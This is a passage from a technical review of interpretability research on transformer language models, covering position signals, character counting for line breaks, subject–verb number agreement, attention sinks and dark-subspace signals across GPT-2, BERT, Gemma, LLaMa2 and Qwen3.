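The smooth curve may also explain why so many heads attend to nearby tokens. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position term is highest at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, so they get high scores too. The QK matrices of many heads contain a small block that acts on the position directions and a diagonal part that strengthens or weakens matches between tokens. The position and context parts are nearly perpendicular, which keeps the position–context terms small.

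Song and Zhong also measured the ratio of the position part's strength to the whole stream's, each taken along its own strongest direction. In GPT-2, this ratio stayed above 0.97 through the first eight layers on ordinary web text and fell to 0.075 after the last. They suggest that the model no longer needs position after the last layer because the next step is the output. The drop fits a signal meant for later components rather than for $W_U$, although the ratio would also fall if the rest of the stream grew.

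BLOOM has no position vectors and instead lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Its ratio started at about 0.01 and rose to 0.14 by the next layer measured, so BLOOM's own components must write something that depends on position. Llama 2, a rotary model, showed a smaller rise, from 0.04 to 0.15. But after the first measurement, nearly all of Llama 2's position part lay along a single direction, so that part may mark a few unusual positions rather than give each position its own code.

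These findings describe what the residual stream contains. Song and Zhong didn't change the position part to test its effect. Wang came closer to a causal test by deleting two position-related directions, which severely damaged copying in GPT-2 small, but this removed them simultaneously for every component that reads them.

### Counting the characters in a line

Some position signals track units other than tokens, such as characters. To break lines in text with a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has used on the current line, even though its input contains only token IDs. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

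In one example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs nine characters including the space, so the model has to start a new line. It combines the current character count with the line width to estimate how many characters remain, then compares this estimate with the length of the next word.

A linear probe, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, recovers the count very accurately after layer 1 ($R^2 = 0.985$), but the model represents the count along a curve rather than a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages twisted through about six dimensions, which captured 95% of their variance. Ten learned features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. At the 42nd character, for example, a feature for counts of about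 35 to 55 was active along with one for 45 to 65. The stretches get wider as the count grows, so the model represents large counts less precisely.

A curve like this makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a single direction would, and it uses fewer dimensions than the 150 needed to give each count its own. Many heads each add part of the curve's bend, because no single head can write a strong enough signal to produce all of it.

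Later attention heads compare the count with the line width, which lies on a curve of its own. Their QK matrices rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a certain offset. A simplified version with circles shows why this works. If the query encodes the count $c$ as the angle $\omega c$, the key encodes the width $w$ as $\omega w$, and the QK matrix adds a turn of $\omega\delta$, the score is

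$$s = \cos\bigl(\omega(w-c-\delta)\bigr)$$

which is highest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain. The previous-token example works in the same way, except that here the head detects a difference between two counts. If the circle covers 150 characters, a head with $\delta = 8$ scores 1.00 when eight characters remain and still 0.88 when 20 remain. One such head is imprecise, but several heads with different offsets can narrow down the answer. That is how Gurnee and colleagues describe the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

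They tested the count signal in two ways. Deleting its subspace in one early layer raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average vector for the real count with the average for another:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x - \mu_{\text{real}} + \mu_{\text{new}}$$

Making this swap at the last two tokens of the "aluminum" example, in three neighbouring early layers, changed whether the model broke the line, even when the swap was restricted to six dimensions.

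These experiments give strong evidence that the model uses the count. They don't isolate the heads that compare the count with the width, because every later component received the altered stream. The evidence that attention reads the count comes mainly from the shape of the QK matrices. Gurnee and colleagues also support this by finding character sequences that interfere with particular attention heads and disrupt the model's line breaks. A cleaner test would change the count only in the queries of the heads that compare it with the width.

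Vocabulary projection probably wouldn't reveal this signal, since the Jacobian lens didn't show the count in the earlier line-breaking experiment. But that experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and researchers mapped the curve in a different model.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the setup on open models and found similar features, each active over a limited stretch of the line. Model size alone didn't determine how well a model placed line breaks. T-Tech also reports that automatic descriptions of the features often missed their role in counting, which is another reason not to rely on such descriptions to interpret a signal.

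### Grammatical number in BERT and Gemma

In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the verb must agree with "author", not the nearer noun "teachers", so the subject's number must travel from one position to another. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) studied this in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks using the context on both sides.

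They trained a linear classifier to distinguish singular subjects from plural ones, removed the direction it used, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this gave up to eight perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$. They then edited the stream vectors:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}(h^\top b_j)\,b_j$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ erases the signal, and $\alpha = 2$ reverses it. The strongest results came from $\alpha = 5$, which reverses the signal and quadruples it. An edit this large may take the stream outside its normal range, although smaller values gave qualitatively similar results.

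Before the edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form 91.7% of the time. After an edit to every position in layer 8, it preferred the wrong form 84.6% of the time. The same edit to words other than nouns and verbs didn't make BERT worse at predicting them, while edits along eight random directions made its predictions far worse. The directions therefore seem fairly specific to number. Results were similar in 25 versions of BERT, each trained from a different random start, so the directions are unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

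Which component reads the signal for grammatical number depends on the layer. In sentences where only the subject reveals the number, editing the subject's position in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. The verb is at another position, so some later attention head must have read the number, or something computed from it, and carried it there. The experiment doesn't identify that head or show whether the signal entered its keys or its values. In layer 12, an edit at the verb's position brought accuracy down to 7.6%. No attention heads or MLPs remain after that edit, so BERT's output layer, which includes its unembedding, reads the signal.

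In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) patched Gemma 2B's activations between sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. Attention head 13.7 had the largest effect at the position where the model predicts the verb. The main direction of its output separated singular subjects from plural ones, and the main identified readers of that direction were a few neurons in the MLPs of the same and later layers.

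Neuron 2069 in layer 13 contributed most. The product of its input weights and the head's output is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. A positive activation raises the logits of words such as "are" and "were", and a negative activation raises those of "is" and "has".

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction they had found in English sentences and added or subtracted it while the model processed Spanish ones. This switched the predicted Spanish verbs between singular and plural. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a head with a similar role, but in Gemma 2 2B, steering fully reversed the preference only for plural subjects. The steering shows that the direction affects verb number, but it changes the head's output for every later component that reads it. The evidence for the neuron's role therefore comes from its weights and its contribution to the logits.

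### Information that is present but not read

A probe can find grammatical number in a vector even if no later component uses it, so Hao and Linzen edited the directions their classifiers found. In earlier work by Ravfogel and others, similar edits changed verb accuracy by at most 35 percentage points, even though probes could detect number.

An edit can also fail when the model still uses the information it targets. In layers 10 to 12, edits along directions learned from the subject's position had no effect on BERT's verbs, but edits worked when Hao and Linzen learned the directions from the verb's position. BERT was still using grammatical number in those layers, though the original directions no longer captured it. Accurate probes can mislead as well, since a linear probe predicted the character count almost perfectly even though the model stores the count on a curve.

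Attention patterns are also a poor guide to which head matters. In Gemma 2B, head 17.4 attends to the subject noun, as expected of a head that handles agreement, but head 13.7 had a larger effect even though it attends broadly across the sentence. Words between the subject and the verb receive information about the subject in the middle layers, so head 13.7 may collect the subject's number from those words. It would then be reading, through attention, a signal that earlier heads wrote, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't test this link separately.

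More recent work covers many more languages but provides less information about which components read the signals. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched the outputs of attention heads in five model families and compared results across 29 languages. Their prompts gave a verb and a pronoun, and the model had to supply the right verb form. The models relied on similar heads across languages whose verbs change with the subject. The heads used for English matched those more closely in the third person singular, where English verbs change too.

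The heads that mattered in languages with agreement put about 29% of their attention on the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages without agreement. Heads shared by two languages also had very similar attention profiles, but each profile has only three categories (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), so high similarity is easy to reach. Gidi and colleagues note that MLPs may read and transform the information these heads carry, but their experiments did not trace this.

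*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looked for the connections that five models need for subject–verb agreement. The circuits it found kept 89.5 to 93.8% of the models' accuracy on average. But circuits from different samples of sentences contained different connections, so it is hard to identify any one connection as the one that carries grammatical number.

The evidence that attention reads a signal is weaker for grammar than for position. The BERT edits show that attention must carry grammatical number to the verb, but none of these studies changes number only at the input to one later head. They also don't show a head using number to decide where to attend, the way the line-breaking heads appear to use the character count.

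### Does number have a token-space analogue?

Grammatical number eventually changes the logits of verbs, but this doesn't rule it out as a channel with no token-space analogue, because any signal that affects a model's predictions must eventually change some logits. The definition depends on whether the signal works through later reads and whether projecting the original write onto the vocabulary reveals its content.

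A plural signal at the subject's position can affect the verb only through attention. At the verb's position in Gemma 2B, part of the signal from head 13.7 may reach the logits directly, but MLPs make most of the direct contribution to the choice of verb. The output of neuron 2069 is easy to read because its vocabulary projection includes forms such as "are", "were" and "weren".

That list describes the neuron's output, not the direction that head 13.7 writes. Projecting the head's direction might also return plural verbs, in which case vocabulary projection could read the signal for grammatical number. The signal still wouldn't represent a particular word, since the same direction changes verbs in both English and Spanish. An abstract signal can therefore have a readable projection if it favours a recognisable group of words, but this is much less likely for a signal such as "eight characters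 remain".

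## How does a model mark the tokens that absorb unused attention?

An induction head has nothing to copy when the current token hasn't appeared before, but it still has to attend somewhere, because softmax makes its attention weights sum to one. If it gives all the tokens in a 100-token text the same score, each gets 1% of the attention, and the head writes the average of their unrelated values to the residual stream.

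The head can avoid this if one token has almost nothing to contribute. Let $v_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$ be what the head takes from position $j$, let $a$ be its attention to the first token, and let $\bar v_i$ be the weighted average of what it takes from the others. Its output is then

$$a\,v_1 + (1-a)\,\bar v_i$$

If $v_1$ is close to zero, attending to the first token shrinks the output without changing its direction. In the 100-token text, raising the first token's score by 8 gives it 97% of the attention and cuts the head's output to about 3% of its previous size.

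The first token is well suited to absorbing unused attention because every later position can attend to it. Many models also begin each text with the same special token, which can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is identical in every text.

Guangxuan Xiao and others named tokens that absorb unused attention "attention sinks" in 2023, while trying to run models on long texts with a limited memory of recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that predictions became far worse once the first few tokens dropped out of that memory, and that keeping just four of them prevented this.

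### A large write in the dark subspace

A head can use the first token as a sink only if something in that token's stream produces a key with a high score. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, traced this signal in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMa2. Cancedda ordered the singular directions of $W_U$ by gain and divided them into 20 equal bands. The band with the lowest gain is the dark subspace, which has 256 of the stream's 5,120 dimensions in the 13B model.

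Cancedda then filtered the output of one MLP at a time and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. In the 13B model, filtering the MLP in layer 0 or layer 3 raised the loss far more than filtering any other. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let the dark band through. The layer 3 MLP writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the first token. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers, where attention heads and MLPs erase it and write the model's next-token prediction in its place.

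The other two models write a similar signal. In the 7B model, the layer 1 MLP writes it, and in the 70B model it builds up in two steps, in layers 2 and 8.

Removing dark signals from the whole stream after a layer also harmed prediction, but that changes every token. Cancedda therefore swapped the filtered signals between texts, at the same layer and position. The first token has the same stream in every text, so the swap left it unchanged and gave every other token signals from a different text. The loss no longer dropped sharply when the filter spared the dark band. When Cancedda filtered only the first token, the sharp drop returned. Cancedda had expected dark directions to hold information for use much later in a text, but concluded that they mainly serve the attention sink.

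Much of the remaining spectrum mattered less. Keeping the dark band but removing the five bands just above it (another 25% of the directions) after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. That increase still means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about a quarter.

Generated text gave weaker evidence. After Cancedda removed directions that are dark to both the embedding matrix and $W_U$, the 13B model often repeated itself, perhaps because heads without a sink copy too much. But in one example, removing the same share of random directions also made it repeat a sentence, while a filter that preserved the sink left the text coherent.

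### Why the logit lens misses it

Vocabulary projection cannot read the sink signal because nearly all of the signal's length lies in directions that $W_U$ barely amplifies. A translation could recover a word from a previous-token signal but not from the sink signal, which is the same whatever the first token is. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each vocabulary token at the start of a text. In LLaMa2 7B and 13B, 99.65% of them triggered the large write. In the 7B model, the streams of tokens that received it pointed in different directions before the write and in almost the same direction afterward.

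Sun and colleagues located the write by its size, without decomposing $W_U$, and found the same MLPs as Cancedda in both models. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on where Cancedda set the boundary between dark and other directions.

### Dark signals at later tokens

Some later tokens also attract attention from much of the text that follows them. In the 13B model, Cancedda found that the dark part of these tokens' streams grew from about layer 13. These tokens could be additional sinks, but their streams had almost no similarity to the first token's, so the result was inconclusive.

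In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (October 2026), Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues tested whether dark signals at later tokens do something else. They intervened in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the dark subspace has 205 of 4,096 dimensions, and never changed the first token.

The first test used 128 sequences, each with 64 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The researchers swapped the dark parts of the streams between sequences, four consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the repeat fell by up to 95% and came close to zero for swaps that began anywhere from layer 4 to 20. Accuracy fell less in the Llama model.

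The control experiment swapped directions from the middle of $W_U$'s spectrum, using enough of them to damage predictions on Wikipedia text as much as swapping the dark subspace did. In Qwen3-8B, this left copying largely intact. For two of the groups of layers, the control had exactly as many dimensions as the dark subspace, so the number of dimensions can't explain the difference in those layers.

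The second test compared information in the prompt with facts the model had learned in training. In two question sets, NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, a passage contradicts common knowledge. One passage, for example, names "Gyanendra of Nepal" as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee, and a model that relies on the passage should prefer that name. Three other sets contain yes-or-no questions about cities, sports and celebrities, with no passage. This time Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled the dark parts among the tokens of each text. The table shows how often the models preferred the target answer when the shuffle covered layers 20 to 23.

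| Questions | Qwen3-8B, unchanged | Qwen3-8B, control | Qwen3-8B, dark | Llama, unchanged | Llama, control | Llama, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 88% | 81% | 22% | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| ConflictQA | 98% | 99% | 54% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Cities | 100% | 83% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sports | 95% | 81% | 93% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Celebrities | 96% | 80% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% |

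In Qwen3-8B, the dark shuffle impaired the model's use of the passage but hardly affected recall. Shuffling only 64 dark dimensions still lowered its NQ-Swap score to 63%. The Llama model showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. The intervention didn't specifically favor remembered answers, because the probability of an unrelated but plausible answer changed in almost the same way.

Strengthening the dark part made both models follow the passage more often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. In the Llama model, a small increase helped most and larger ones helped less, probably because they pushed the residual stream outside its normal range.

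Kuleshova and colleagues also used the dark share of a stream vector's length to detect answers that the supplied text doesn't support:

$$\mathrm{DMR}(h) = \frac{\lVert P_{\mathrm{dark}}\,h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{dark}}$ projects the vector onto the dark subspace. A low ratio suggests that the model is relying less on the text. On one set of questions with LLaMa2 7B, the score separated supported from unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random subspace of the same size gave 0.52. A detector that also uses a measure of recalled knowledge had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.77 across six models and three tasks, which is competitive with other methods but far from reliable.

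These results weaken Cancedda's conclusion that the dark subspace is mainly for sinks. Cancedda judged the swaps by average loss on ordinary text, but Kuleshova and colleagues found that this loss stays close to normal under most dark swaps, even when copying collapses. Cancedda's measure may have been too coarse to detect the second use. The evidence for the sink itself still stands, because Kuleshova and colleagues didn't change the first token. They also didn't test these interventions on LLaMa2.

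It is also unclear how the dark signals help a model use its context. Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that they influence where attention heads look. A previous-token signal in the dark subspace would fit, because swapping it between positions would make induction heads attend to the wrong positions. Alternatively, the swap may disturb sinks other than the first token. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can receive the same kind of large write as the first token, so protecting the first token doesn't protect every sink. Measuring how the swap changes each head's attention could help separate these explanations.

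### Neurons that switch heads off

The mechanism depends on both the sink's key and the head's query, which must give the sink a high score when the head isn't needed and a low one when it is. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in GPT-2 medium that write signals for such queries at the attending position.

The first token is a good off switch in this model. In the median head, what the head takes from it is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. To find neurons that might control the switch, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output direction $w$, scaled to length 1, by a head's QK matrix and the stream at the first token:

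$$h = w^\top W_{QK}\,x_1$$

The neuron's write should increase the head's attention to the first token if the score is positive and reduce it if the score is negative. This is Q-composition with a single neuron as the writer.

Neuron 3,594 in layer 4 scored highest for head 0 in layer 5. The researchers deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input only, at tokens in the second half of the context. When the neuron was active, this reduced the head's attention to the first token and made its output vector longer, so the neuron normally suppresses the head. The paper gives five more examples, including some neurons that activate heads instead.

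This is good evidence of a channel, but it doesn't show how much the switch affects the model's predictions. The signal only raises or lowers one head's activity and doesn't encode a word. The paper doesn't report whether these neurons write in the dark subspace.

The same paper found another use for directions that $W_U$ hardly reads. A neuron in the last layer, with no attention heads after it, has large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. It acts through the final normalisation step instead. When active, it makes the final stream vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector. This brings the logits closer together without changing their order much, which makes the model less confident.

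### How the mark forms

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the mark in GPT-2 small to the first token's position vector. The first layer's MLP turns this vector into one with a few very large coordinates, and many later heads' keys depend on exactly those coordinates. GPT-2's query bias is constant, so multiplying it by a token's key adds the same bonus to that token's attention score from every attending position. The large coordinates make this bonus unusually large for the first token.

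The researchers tested each part on 300 passages of ordinary text, mathematics and code. They measured how strongly tokens in the second half of each passage attended to the passage's first token, and averaged the results over most of the later layers.

| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the first token's embedding but keep its position vector | 56.1% |
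| Replace the first position vector with the second | 1.7% |
| Swap the MLP's version of the first two position signals | 3.5% |
| Swap the original position vectors at the same point in the network | 55.7% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Remove three key coordinates where the signal is largest | 36.7% |
| Remove three random key coordinates | 56.3% |

The mark therefore depends on position rather than on which token comes first, and later heads read the MLP's version of it. Many newer models have no position vectors or query biases and still develop sinks, so this can't be the only mechanism.

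Llama models mark the first token with enormous values in a few coordinates of its residual stream. Sun and colleagues explain that this token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text. This turns its stream toward a direction that triggers one or two early MLPs to write the enormous values. Normalisation then shrinks almost everything else in the stream. If one of 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 and the others are about 1, the others shrink to about 0.06. The first token's key is then nearly the same in every text, and a head can learn queries that match it.

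*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces sinks to a sudden increase in the first token's size, and argues that this change, rather than softmax, causes them. This may be how sinks arise in the models the paper examines, but Sun and colleagues' training experiments show that sinks can form without a large write. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are among a model's heads.

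| Design | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function of each coordinate | 61.0% | 153 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Gate on each head that depends on the current stream | 6.4% | 186 |

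### Does the mark disappear when the sink does?

The most direct way to remove sinks, shown in the last row of the table, is to add a gate that multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The head can then write almost nothing, wherever it attends. A fixed gate doesn't help, because the head has to turn on and off depending on the text. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result. Gating each coordinate of the heads' outputs reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average maximum activation from 1,053 to 94.

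The pattern also appears in released models. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker sinks and no especially large activations at the first token in Qwen3-Next, which has gates. GPT-OSS instead gives each head a learned sink outside the text, and attention sinks on real tokens disappear, along with the very large activations that usually accompany them. Both models still have some coordinates that are large at nearly every token, so these coordinates can't mark one token as the sink. Qiu and colleagues think they help normalisation rescale the rest of the stream.

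The large write therefore disappears in these models, but that doesn't prove the mark is gone. Sun and colleagues' models with extra normalisation also have small activations, yet their heads still attend to the first token. The fall in attention to that token is better evidence that the mark has lost its function. None of these studies measured how much of the first token's stream lies in the dark subspace, so a weak signal could remain there even if few heads use it.
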